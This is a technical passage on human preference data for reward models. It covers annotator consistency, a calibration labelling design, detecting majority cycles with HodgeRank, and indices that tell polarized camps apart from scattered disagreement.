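The choice of annotators matters for small samples. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Their headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They also say filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

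Filtering annotators by this ratio could therefore make the data stricter without making them more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so developers could not use those traits to screen annotators in advance.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives some evidence about whether they disagreed through carelessness. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified the label. They looked at posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially,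 and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Those annotators had evidently read the same content and judged it differently. But a person can read a borderline post carefully and still choose a different label the next day, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post can't separate different standards from noise.

Even a reliable estimate of τ does not establish that people hold different values. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently disagree with one who takes it to mean "supportive", although they might agree if the instructions were clearer. Repeating the questions would not distinguish this difference in interpretation from a lasting difference in values, so researchers need interviews or written reasons to identify it.

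### A labelling design for a calibration subset

A developer can estimate all three quantities for the whole dataset by repeating only a small calibration subset of the questions. The following design combines the proofs with practical advice from Ghafouri and colleagues, but the specific numbers are suggestions.

1. **Sample the pairs.** Draw 300 pairs of responses at random from the full dataset. Choosing only divisive pairs would exaggerate the amount of disagreement.
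2. **Overlap the annotators.** Recruit 100 people in the same way as for the main dataset. Give each of them 30 pairs, so that ten people judge each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues' own costing example has one annotator per item, which would measure disagreement within people but not across them.
3. **Offer real alternatives to choosing.** The options are "first is better", "second is better", "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't compare". Acceptability needs a separate question about each response.
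4. **Repeat a third of the questions.** A week or more later, show each person 10 of their 30 pairs again, mixed with at least 20 new ones. Pick the 10 at random before the first session, so that the first answers can't influence the selection.
5. **Randomize the order** of the two responses separately at every showing, and record it along with the annotator's identity and the time taken to answer.
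6. **Include a few pairs of identical responses** to catch people who are not reading.
7. **Run a forced-choice version.** Give the same 300 pairs to another 50 people, 30 pairs each, without the option to decline.

The analysis codes a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and any other answer as 0. It multiplies each person's two answers to the same pair of responses and averages the products. It then does the same for answers from different people, averaging within each pair before averaging across pairs. The different-person average estimates μ², and subtracting it from the same-person average gives τ. The share of zeros is α. If the same-person average were 0.60, the different-person average 0.16 and α 0.25, then τ would be 0.44. The remaining 0.15 (1 − 0.16 − 0.44 − 0.25) would be fluctuation in people's strict choices.

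The forced-choice version tests the assumption that people without a preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. If longer responses, or those shown first, do better there than in the version with alternatives, these people are not choosing at random, and the margins in the main dataset have the same bias.

With 1,000 repeated questions, the average product of a person's two answers in the example should be accurate to within about 0.05, or somewhat less accurate because each person answers ten of the repeats. Resampling whole annotators gives a suitable confidence interval for τ. Ten repeats are too few to judge an individual. Someone who contradicts their earlier answers 20% of the time on average has a 12% chance of doing so at least four times in ten, so dropping everyone who does would remove many ordinary annotators.

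The design requires 5,500 answers, plus the filler questions in the second session and the identical pairs. At $0.50 per answer, the rate Ghafouri and colleagues use to estimate costs, the 5,500 answers would cost $2,750. The filler questions add no cost if they come from the main dataset's labelling queue.

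## Checking for majority cycles

No scores can agree with every majority in a majority cycle, because they would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Ordinary pairwise choices are enough to find such a cycle in a sample, but it is harder to tell whether the cycle also exists in the population, because small samples produce many cycles by chance.

### Why only a cycle rules out agreement

The theorem by Liu and colleagues also establishes that only a cycle can prevent scores from agreeing with every majority. If there is no cycle, at least one response loses to no other, because otherwise stepping from each response to one that beats it would eventually return to an earlier response and complete a cycle. We can give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Every majority then favours the response with the higher score.

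Data without a majority cycle may still fit the Bradley-Terry model badly. TWO DISSENTERS is an example. Nash learning and maximal lotteries don't need scores, so they can be used even when the data has a cycle.

Liu and colleagues also prove that any cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so a developer needs to check only triples. In a longer cycle, a majority preference between two responses that aren't neighbours always forms a shorter cycle with some of the others, whichever response is preferred. This shortcut can fail if some pairs are tied. For example, four annotators might rank four responses *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. Majorities of three to one prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, but a ties with c and b ties with d, so no three responses form a cycle.

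The strength of a cycle is also limited. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so if the same annotators rank all three responses, those majorities average at most two-thirds. CYCLE is at this limit. If every majority in a set of full rankings is larger than two-thirds, there is no cycle.

### The theorem that cycles become near certain

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost unavoidable as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator independently draws a ranking from a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight and builds the ranking from the top. Each place goes to one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. If there are at least three annotators and all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, then for n responses

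P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of annotators and the two limits.

For example, suppose three annotators each rank the responses at random, and we split the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the other groups. With 30 responses, the chance that at least one of the ten groups contains a cycle is 44%, and with 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true chance of a cycle is higher, because this calculation ignores triples that span several groups.

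We can infer little from the theorem about how often people's preferences really form cycles. In a Luce model, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The population therefore has a shared scoring, and its majorities contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling a fixed number of annotators while adding ever more responses, many of which must have similar weights.

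Adding annotators, by contrast, makes cycles rarer if the weights differ and the number of responses is fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gets this backwards when it describes the result as one about a growing pool of annotators.

Assuming independent draws from a Luce model also leaves out preference patterns that prevent cycles. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and their majorities never form a cycle, however many responses there are. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen et al., 2026) uses this condition to identify when AI benchmarks can produce a consistent ranking. The condition may also hold for many prompts in preference data, since length is the most common cause of disagreement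 in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Finally, a cycle anywhere counts in the theorem, even one among responses that nobody would want a model to produce. Liu and colleagues separately prove that, under the same assumptions, the chance that a majority winner exists shrinks roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and as 1/n with any even number. A prompt with only two responses can't have a cycle.

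### Finding a cycle and measuring its size

A developer can check each prompt in three steps.

1. **Build the majority graph.** Draw a point for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each majority contest. Leave out ties, and keep a separate list of pairs that nobody judged.
2. **Look for cycles.** Remove any response that has no arrow pointing to it, along with its own arrows, and repeat. If this removes every response, there is no cycle, and the order of removal is a ranking that agrees with every majority. If it stops early, the remaining responses contain a cycle.
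3. **Measure the size.** For every possible order of the responses, add up the margins of the majorities that the order contradicts. The smallest total is the size of the conflict.

Counting the majorities that must be reversed to remove all cycles can give a different answer from adding up their margins. Suppose response x beats y by a margin of 0.9, and two other responses each lose to y and beat x, all by margins of 0.1. Reversing the majority for x over y breaks both cycles, at a total margin of 0.9. Reversing one small majority in each cycle also breaks both, but the total margin is only 0.2, so it contradicts far fewer annotators. The total margin is therefore usually more informative than the count.

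The order with the smallest total also has the smallest average swap distance to the annotators' rankings, and is called the Kemeny ranking. In CYCLE, the best order contradicts one majority with a margin of 1/3, which accounts for its average distance being 4/3 rather than 1 as in TWO DISSENTERS. Finding the Kemeny ranking is computationally hard for long lists, but a computer can quickly check all 40,320 possible orders of eight responses.

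The report on each prompt should also list the responses in the cycle. A cycle among responses that all lose to a majority winner, as in the four-response example from Liu and colleagues, matters less than one among the leading candidates. Two of the majorities in that cycle are only 51 to 49, so one annotator in a hundred could break it by switching sides.

### Separating scores from cycles with HodgeRank

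HodgeRank divides the margins into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced the method for large, incomplete sets of ratings. It chooses scores s that minimize

Σ n(x, y) · [m(x, y) − (s(x) − s(y))]²,

where the sum runs over all judged pairs, n(x, y) is the number of judgments of the pair, and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y. The errors that remain are the cyclic part. Its share is the sum of their squares divided by the sum of the squared margins, both weighted by n(x, y). This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it is easy to solve even for long lists.

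If every pair has the same number of judgments, a response's score is its average margin against all responses, with its margin against itself counted as 0. In CYCLE, each response wins one contest by 1/3 and loses another by 1/3, so all the scores are 0 and the cyclic share is 100%.

In TWO DISSENTERS, the scores of a, b and c are 2/9, 0 and −2/9. These scores predict margins of 2/9 for a over b, 2/9 for b over c and 4/9 for a over c, but the actual margins are all 1/3. Each prediction is off by 1/9, so the cyclic share is (3 × 1/81) / (3 × 1/9) = 1/9, even though there is no majority cycle.

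| Data | Margins (first over second, second over third, first over third) | Cyclic share | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYCLE | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 100% | yes |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11% | no |
| Everyone holds *abc* | 1, 1, 1 | 11% | no |
| Colour example (blue, red, green) | 1/5, 1, 1/5 | 31% | no |
| Exact Bradley-Terry odds of 2, 2 and 4 to 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 3/5 | 0.3% | no |

Margins can have a cyclic part even when annotators are unanimous, because score differences add up along a ranking but a margin can't exceed 1. For n responses, the cyclic share is then (n − 2)/(3n), which is 27% for ten responses and approaches a third for long lists. The cyclic share is therefore not a reliable measure of conflict among annotators.

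*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) makes the same distinction with an example that adds a pure cycle to three equally spaced scores. The example has a majority cycle only when the cycle has more than twice the weight of the scores, which puts the cyclic share above two-thirds. For any three responses, a cyclic share below one-third rules out a majority cycle, and a share above two-thirds guarantees one. Between these values, the developer has to check the majority graph.

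A cyclic part can matter even when there is no majority cycle. In the colour example, it is large enough that HodgeRank puts red first, as the Borda rule does, although a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours.

Jiang and colleagues also allow log-odds instead of margins. With log-odds, the cyclic part is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry scores reproduce every choice probability, so the last row of the table drops from 0.3% to 0. TWO DISSENTERS stays at 11% because its odds are two to one on every pair. Log-odds are better for testing the Bradley-Terry model, but they are infinite for unanimous pairs unless the developer adds a small correction, such as half a vote to each side.

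If annotators judged only some of the pairs, HodgeRank can further divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies within triples and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food critics who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is local, so the ranking of the groups is reliable even though the order within each group is not. For a reward model, the equivalent would be scores that separate good responses from bad ones but don't order the good ones reliably.

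### How noise creates cycles

Suppose annotators have no preference among three responses, and a separate coin toss decides each of the three pairs. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. The rate is the same if an odd number of people judge each pair by tossing their own coins and the majority decides.

Cycles are less common if the same people rank all three responses, because each ranking is consistent. Three annotators can combine their rankings in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a cycle. As the number of random rankings grows, the rate rises to about 9%. The right baseline therefore depends on who judged which pairs.

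Real preferences reduce the rate of cycles in samples slowly. Suppose the population has a shared scoring in which 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that 69% prefer a to c. The next table shows how often a sample contains a cycle if different people judge each pair.

| Judgments per pair | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 9 | 12% |
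| 25 | 4% |

With three judgments per pair, almost a fifth of such triples would appear to have no consistent target, even though each has a shared scoring.

### Testing for more cycles than chance

To test a whole dataset, a developer can compare the number of prompts that contain a cycle with the number expected from noise.

1. Fit a shared scoring to the choices on each prompt.
2. Use those scores to simulate a new dataset with the same number of judgments on each pair. If different people judged each pair, draw every choice separately. If the same people judged all the pairs, draw a full ranking for each person from a Luce model.
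3. Count the prompts that contain a cycle in the simulated data.
4. Repeat the simulation about 2,000 times, and record how often it produces at least as many cycles as the real data.

Scores fitted to a few judgments tend to be too far apart, for the same reason that small samples overstate agreement, so the simulations would contain too few cycles. To correct for this, the developer can estimate one distribution of score gaps for the whole dataset and simulate from that. A simpler check is to compare the share of triples that form cycles with 25%. When each pair has an odd number of separate judgments, no single set of scores produces a higher share on average, so noise around one set of scores can't explain a significantly higher rate.

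An excess of cycles is evidence against a shared scoring, but it doesn't prove that the population has a majority cycle. Suppose nearly everyone prefers a to b and b to c, but a and c are tied. About half of all samples would contain a cycle, although the population has none. Establishing a particular cycle requires each of its three majorities to be statistically significant on its own. In the strongest balanced cycle possible, every pair splits exactly two to one, and reaching significance at the usual 5% level with a one-sided test takes 30 judgments per pair.

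Ten annotators who rank all three responses can never establish a cycle this way, because each majority would need at least nine of the ten, and the majorities in a cycle average at most two-thirds. Few preference datasets have enough judgments to confirm a cycle on a single prompt, so the count over many prompts is usually the only practical test. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead builds the split from HodgeRank into a statistical model, which estimates the cyclic part and its uncertainty together.

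### How often cycles occur in real data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted majority cycles among responses to the same prompt in human preference data. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Researchers usually pool these votes across prompts, so the cycles they find are between models, not responses.

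*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyzed 33,000 of these conversations across 20 models and found a cycle among three low-ranked ones. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same three models as a violation of transitivity but reports that the data still have a majority winner. A single cycle among closely matched models is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce it.

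*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) estimates how much cyclicity noise alone would produce in Arena votes. It started with 57,477 comparisons, dropped ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, leaving 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share of the log-odds was 4.2%. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the best Bradley-Terry fit, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only 5% of the time, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the observed share (p = 0.008).

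The departure from shared scores is real but small. No individual triple of models stood out after accounting for the number Xing examined, and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The departure may also come from pooling different prompts and voters. The test rejects an exact Bradley-Terry fit, but that fit can fail without any majority cycles.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found a pattern that could cause such a misfit without any cycle. In 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their Bradley-Terry scores predicted. The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this improved predictions but barely changed the leaderboard order, so the errors were mainly in the size of the majorities, not in which model they favored.

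Outside AI, majority cycles appear in a minority of cases but are not rare. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 majority graphs without ties from PrefLib, a library of preference data that includes film ratings, sushi rankings, Formula 1 results and political elections. About 60 (17%) contained a cycle. A graph counts towards this total even if it has only one small cycle, and some of the graphs have many alternatives. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes large amounts of intransitivity as rare in pairwise competitions.

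Several alignment papers report far more cycles, but these don't come from majorities of people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests its General Preference Model on four sets of cyclic preferences, each with 216 to 363 examples. The cycles were built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that an AI system rated on several criteria. One response might beat another on honesty, for example, while the second beats a third on helpfulness. The new model predicted these preferences with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model. Any model that gives each response a single score was bound to do badly, because such scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The experiment shows that the new model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026)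 builds its test data from the same ratings in a similar way.

Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles by treating benchmark measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters that rank language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, majority voting among accuracy, speed and brevity ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many triples of metrics and counted a subject if any triple produced a cycle. Speed and accuracy often conflict for technical reasons, so this rate does not indicate how often human annotators' majority preferences form cycles.

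Other research looks for cycles in the choices of language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but tested the consistency of AI judges, not the human choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a language model's repeated choices can come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, much as CYCLE comes from three consistent groups of annotators.

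Developers can also use apparent cycles to decide where to collect more labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model as an approximation to preferences that may be partly cyclic, and concentrates labelling on near-ties and local cycles. Extra judgments should remove most cycles that came from noise and let developers confirm those that remain. But to estimate how common cycles are, developers should use a separate random sample of prompts, because prompts chosen for their apparent cycles would make the estimate too high.

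## Telling two camps from a spread of opinions

TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS have identical majority margins, but a developer should treat them differently. The annotators in TWO CAMPS hold only two different rankings, while those in ALL ORDERS hold six. Measures that compare whole rankings can distinguish the two profiles if the same annotators have ranked at least three responses.

### One number with three names

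Subtracting the average-margin score from 1 gives a number that is 0 for a unanimous group and 1 when every pair is tied. Researchers have called this number "diversity", "polarization" and "disagreement".

In *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, Hashemi and Endriss (2014) include the disputed number, up to a constant factor, among several measures of diversity. They distinguish three meanings of diversity: the number of distinct rankings in a group, the total distance between its members' rankings, and the total distance from those rankings to a compromise. The disputed number measures the third, with the majority preferences as the compromise.

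They defend the name on practical grounds, arguing that the less diverse a group's preferences are, the easier it should be to reach a decision everyone can accept. They tested this on a million random profiles, each with 50 voters and five alternatives, measuring diversity as the total swap distance between voters. As diversity rose, majority cycles became more common, majority winners became rarer, and voting rules agreed less often on the winner. These results show that disagreement makes collective decisions harder, but not whether the difficulty came from opposing camps or a spread of opinions. A later presentation, *Measuring Diversity of Preferences* (Hashemi and Endriss, 2015), compared CYCLE, TWO CAMPS and a profile in which each voter had a different ranking, and asked which was most diverse.

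Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, call the number polarization. They start from the case of two alternatives, where a group is most polarized if half of it prefers each one, and average this over all pairs. Their follow-up paper, *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (2017), lets some pairs count more than others and derives the measure from two axioms:

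- **Regularity.** Polarization is between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a unanimous group and 1 for a group split evenly between a ranking and its reverse.
- **Additivity.** If two groups have no majorities in opposite directions, the polarization of the combined group is the average of theirs, weighted by size.

These axioms imply that TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS are equally polarized. ALL ORDERS consists of three pairs of opposed annotators: *abc* and *cba*, *acb* and *bca*, *bac* and *cab*. By regularity, each pair has a polarization of 1. Each pair is evenly split on every comparison, so additivity applies, and the combined group also has a polarization of 1. Anyone who thinks three different disagreements divide a group less sharply than one has to reject additivity.

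Faliszewski and colleagues reject the result. They understand polarization as two opposing camps with few people in between, and they cite political research that describes extreme polarization as a loss of diversity. A number that reaches its maximum both for two camps and for a spread of opinions therefore can't measure either polarization or diversity, and they call it disagreement.

Karpov (2016), in *Preference diversity orderings*, takes a third view, that polarization is one aspect of diversity. He proposes two new ways to rank profiles by diversity, and they order TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS differently. One always ranks an even split between opposite rankings as the most diverse. The other, based on the geometric mean of the distances between people's rankings, puts ALL ORDERS (1.18) above TWO CAMPS (1.12). Karpov concludes that different research goals need different indices.

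The dispute is partly about words, but "disagreement" is the safest term in a report on preference data, because readers told that a dataset is highly polarized will expect to find two groups in it.

Simple counts are unreliable too. Ammann and Puppe (2025) point out in *Preference diversity* that if diversity means the number of different pairwise preferences in a group, two people with opposite rankings already reach the maximum. Counting distinct rankings gives two for TWO CAMPS and six for ALL ORDERS, but a single annotator's mistake then adds as much to the count as a whole camp. Hashemi and Endriss prove that this count is the only method that satisfies three simple axioms. They suggest reading the theorem as an impossibility result because, of the four measures they plotted, the count was worst at distinguishing students' real course preferences from random rankings.

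### Counting the rankings a group needs

The indices that Faliszewski and colleagues propose depend on how well a few rankings can represent everyone. Choose k rankings so that the total swap distance from each annotator to the nearest one is as small as possible, and call that total T(k). With k = 1, the best choice is the Kemeny ranking. For n annotators and K pairs of responses,

polarization = 2 × (T(1) − T(2)) / (n × K)

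diversity = (T(1) + T(2)/2 + T(3)/3 + … + T(n)/n) / (n × K).

Polarization is high if one ranking represents the group badly and two represent it well. Diversity is high if the group remains hard to represent even with many rankings.

In TWO CAMPS, any single ranking has a total distance of 9, and using two rankings reduces it to 0. With six annotators and three pairs, n × K is 18. Polarization is therefore 2 × 9/18 = 1, and diversity is 9/18 = 0.5.

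The six rankings in ALL ORDERS form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap: *abc*, *acb*, *cab*, *cba*, *bca*, *bac*. Whichever ranking we choose, the annotators are at distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from it, so T(1) is 9 again. If we choose *abc* and *cba*, the other four annotators are each one swap from the nearer one, so T(2) is 4. Each further ranking matches one more annotator exactly, so the remaining totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Polarization is 2 × (9 − 4)/18 = 0.56, and diversity is (9 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/18 = 0.71.

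| Profile | T(1) | T(2) | T(3) | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE DISSENTER | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| CYCLE | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| TWO CAMPS | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| ALL ORDERS | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The totals are more informative than either index. CYCLE scores moderately on both, but its total falls to 0 at k = 3, so it consists of three groups whose members fully agree with each other. Faliszewski and colleagues use the term fragmentation for a division into several clearly separate camps.

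The polarization index also combines the size of the groups with the distance between them. Suppose three annotators hold *abc* and three hold *acb*. Summarizing them with one central ranking leaves a total distance of 3, and using two leaves none, so polarization is 0.33. An even split over the order of the two lowest-ranked responses thus scores the same as ONE DISSENTER, where one person reverses the other five's ranking. A developer should report each group's size and central ranking along with the index.

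### Why most preference data can't show camps

When annotators rank only two responses, two camps can't be distinguished from a spread of opinions. The only possible rankings are *ab* and *ba*, so an even split between them is both TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS. Polarization is then 1 minus the absolute margin, and diversity is half of that, so neither index adds information to the agreement score. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 compare two responses per prompt, so their data can't be used to tell which kind of disagreement a given prompt produced.

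With three responses the indices work, but ALL ORDERS still has a fairly high polarization of 0.56, because every ranking in it has an exact opposite. This value falls to 0.23 with eight responses, 0.13 with 20 and 0.02 with 500. Diversity for a complete scatter instead grows with the number of responses and has no fixed maximum, although it is always 0.5 for an even split between opposite rankings. Neither index can be compared between prompts with different numbers of responses.

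Too few annotators can also make a scatter of opinions look like two camps. With only two annotators, T(2) is always 0, and polarization is their swap distance divided by K. Two people who rank at random therefore have an average polarization of 0.5, however many responses they rank, although the population's polarization is 0.23 with eight responses. Their average diversity is 0.25, which is too low even for three responses, where the population's diversity is 0.71.

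Most projects don't collect full rankings, but many have the same annotators judge pairs from many prompts. A developer can treat each annotator's list of choices as the ranking and use the number of questions on which two annotators chose differently as the distance between them. The formulas stay the same, with K as the number of questions. This can find camps that extend across prompts, such as people who like long answers and people who like short ones, but not a camp that exists on only one prompt. Can and colleagues mention a related measure by Costantini and colleagues for yes-or-no answers, which accounts for whether opinions on different issues are correlated.

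Chance alone can also produce a polarization score above zero. If everyone answers 20 questions by tossing a coin, polarization is 0.18 even with an unlimited number of annotators, because some people's answers will happen to be closer to one pattern than to its opposite.

### Computing the indices

With few responses, a computer can find T(2) by trying every pair of rankings. Five responses have 120 possible rankings and 7,140 pairs, so the search takes almost no time. Eight responses have about 813 million pairs. For long lists, even T(1) is computationally hard to find with as few as four annotators.

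The main shortcut is to consider only rankings that some annotator gave. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that this at most doubles the total distance. If an ideal central ranking isn't in the data, we can replace it with the nearest annotator's ranking. That ranking is no further from the ideal one than any group member's ranking is, so each member's distance at most doubles.

Choosing the best k of the annotators' rankings is still hard, and the researchers compared three ways of approximating it. Local search starts with any k rankings and replaces one at a time, as long as each swap lowers the total. It guarantees only a total within ten times the optimum, but it performed well in practice. Greedy search, which adds one ranking at a time and never removes any, sometimes failed badly. Using local search to improve the greedy result did about as well as local search alone.

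The greedy search did worst on a profile with two large opposed groups and a few scattered votes. It first chose a ranking in the middle, the best single compromise, then added one of the two camps and never found the other. Its total was 482 swaps too high, which lowered the polarization index by 0.36. A developer who uses greedy search to look for camps is most likely to miss them when they are obvious, so local search from several starting points is better.

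The main experiment covered 292 profiles, each with 96 voters and eight candidates. Most came from random models, and a few drew on real data, including a 2002 election in Dublin and a survey about sushi. The agreement, polarization and diversity indices each had a correlation below −0.9 with a profile's distance from the matching extreme case (identical rankings, two camps with opposite rankings, or an approximation of all possible rankings). Adding noise to a single shared ranking moved profiles from agreement towards diversity. A model in which voters tend to copy earlier votes produced profiles between agreement and polarization. The Dublin profiles were fairly diverse.

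These results show that the indices behave sensibly between the extremes. They are weaker evidence that the indices capture what people mean by polarization, because the extreme cases also guided the design of the formulas. None of the profiles came from annotators judging model responses.

### Combining group size and distance

Economists faced a similar problem with income. Standard measures of inequality don't show whether a population forms distinct classes, so in 1994 Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure based on antagonism between people. In their model, a person's antagonism towards someone else depends on *identification*, which grows with the size of the person's own group, and *alienation*, which grows with the distance between the two people. Adding this up over everyone gives

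polarization = Σ_i Σ_j p_i^(1+α) × p_j × d(i, j),

where p_i is the share of people in group i, d(i, j) is the distance between groups i and j, and α sets the importance of identification.

The measure was designed for positions on a line, such as incomes, so its axioms don't automatically hold for rankings. We can still put swap distances into the formula. With α = 0, it gives the average swap distance between two annotators, which is 1.5 for both TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS. With α = 1, TWO CAMPS scores 0.75 and ALL ORDERS 0.25. The difference comes from identification, since each person in TWO CAMPS shares a ranking with two others, while no one in ALL ORDERS shares a ranking with anyone.

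In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) trace this feature to one of Esteban and Ray's axioms. The axiom says that if a population has one large group and two small ones close to each other, merging the small groups at their midpoint should raise polarization. They prove that it does exactly when α is greater than 0. They also show that the original model, which treats people as infinitely divisible, needlessly excludes many reasonable measures. Another axiom requires each extra unit of distance to add at least as much alienation as the one before. If annotators who disagree on ten pairs are hardly more at odds than those who disagree on eight, a developer can drop that axiom, let alienation level off, and keep the others.

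The formula works poorly when applied directly to rankings. With eight responses and a little noise, hardly any two annotators give exactly the same ranking, so nearly every group has one member. Identification is then the same for everyone, and the measure again depends only on the average distance, which can't distinguish two camps from a spread of opinions. The formula works better on groups that have been identified first, for example with the central rankings behind T(2).

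### Finding the responses that divide people

The measures so far describe a whole profile. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, instead calculate how much each response divides annotators. To score response a, they take another response b and split the annotators into those who prefer a to b and those who prefer b to a. For each group, they calculate the average share of the other responses that annotators rank below a. The divisiveness of a is the difference between the two groups' averages, averaged over all choices of b.

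In TWO CAMPS, those who prefer a to b rank a first and the others rank it last, so a has a divisiveness of 1, as does c. Everyone ranks b second, so its divisiveness is 0. In ALL ORDERS, each response has a divisiveness of 2/3. (A formula in the paper implies 1/2 here, but the paper's definition gives 2/3.) Divisiveness therefore differs between responses when people fall into two camps, but is the same for every response when opinions are completely scattered.

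An optional weight makes evenly split comparisons count more by multiplying each difference by (4 × p × (1 − p))^α, where p is the share of people who prefer a to b. Colley and colleagues relate the version with α = 1 to the Esteban–Ray measure. The next table uses α = 1 for both and rescales Esteban–Ray so that TWO CAMPS scores 1.

| Profile | Esteban–Ray | Divisiveness of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
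| ONE DISSENTER | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| CYCLE | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| TWO CAMPS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ALL ORDERS | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

ONE DISSENTER, a large united group with a single opponent, is more polarized than ALL ORDERS by the Esteban–Ray measure but less polarized by the drop from one ranking to two. The first measure classes it as polarized and the second as close to consensus, so whether one dataset is more polarized than another depends on the measure.

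Without the weight, a single dissenter can dominate the results. In an example from the paper, ten people rank six items. Nine of them put item b first and item c last, and one person does the reverse. Five people rank item a second and item e fifth, and the other five swap them. The unweighted measure gives b and c the maximum score of 1, and a and e only 0.49. With α = 1, a and e score 0.41, and b and c score 0.36. The weighted version suits questions of taste, where one odd ranking is probably a slip, but the unweighted one may be better for safety, where a developer wants to know about a lone objection.

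Divisiveness needs less data than the other measures in this section. It requires annotators who compared a with b and also a with some third response, but no one has to rank the whole list.

### Checking that the groups are real

A second central ranking can't make the fit worse, so any dataset with some disagreement can be split into two groups. Suppose all annotators share the ranking *abc* but make mistakes, and a ranking's probability halves with each adjacent swap that separates it from *abc*. About 38% of annotators then give exactly *abc*. The polarization index is 0.22 even with unlimited data, though the population has no camps.

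The polarization index therefore needs a baseline. A developer can simulate many datasets of the same size from a single shared ranking, with enough noise to match the observed disagreement, and record how often their polarization is at least as high as in the real data. Random rankings provide a second baseline. Faliszewski and colleagues generated sets of rankings from both models and from a mixture of two noisy groups around opposite rankings. Simulating that mixture shows whether the method would detect camps of a given size, which helps a developer judge whether a negative result is evidence against such camps.

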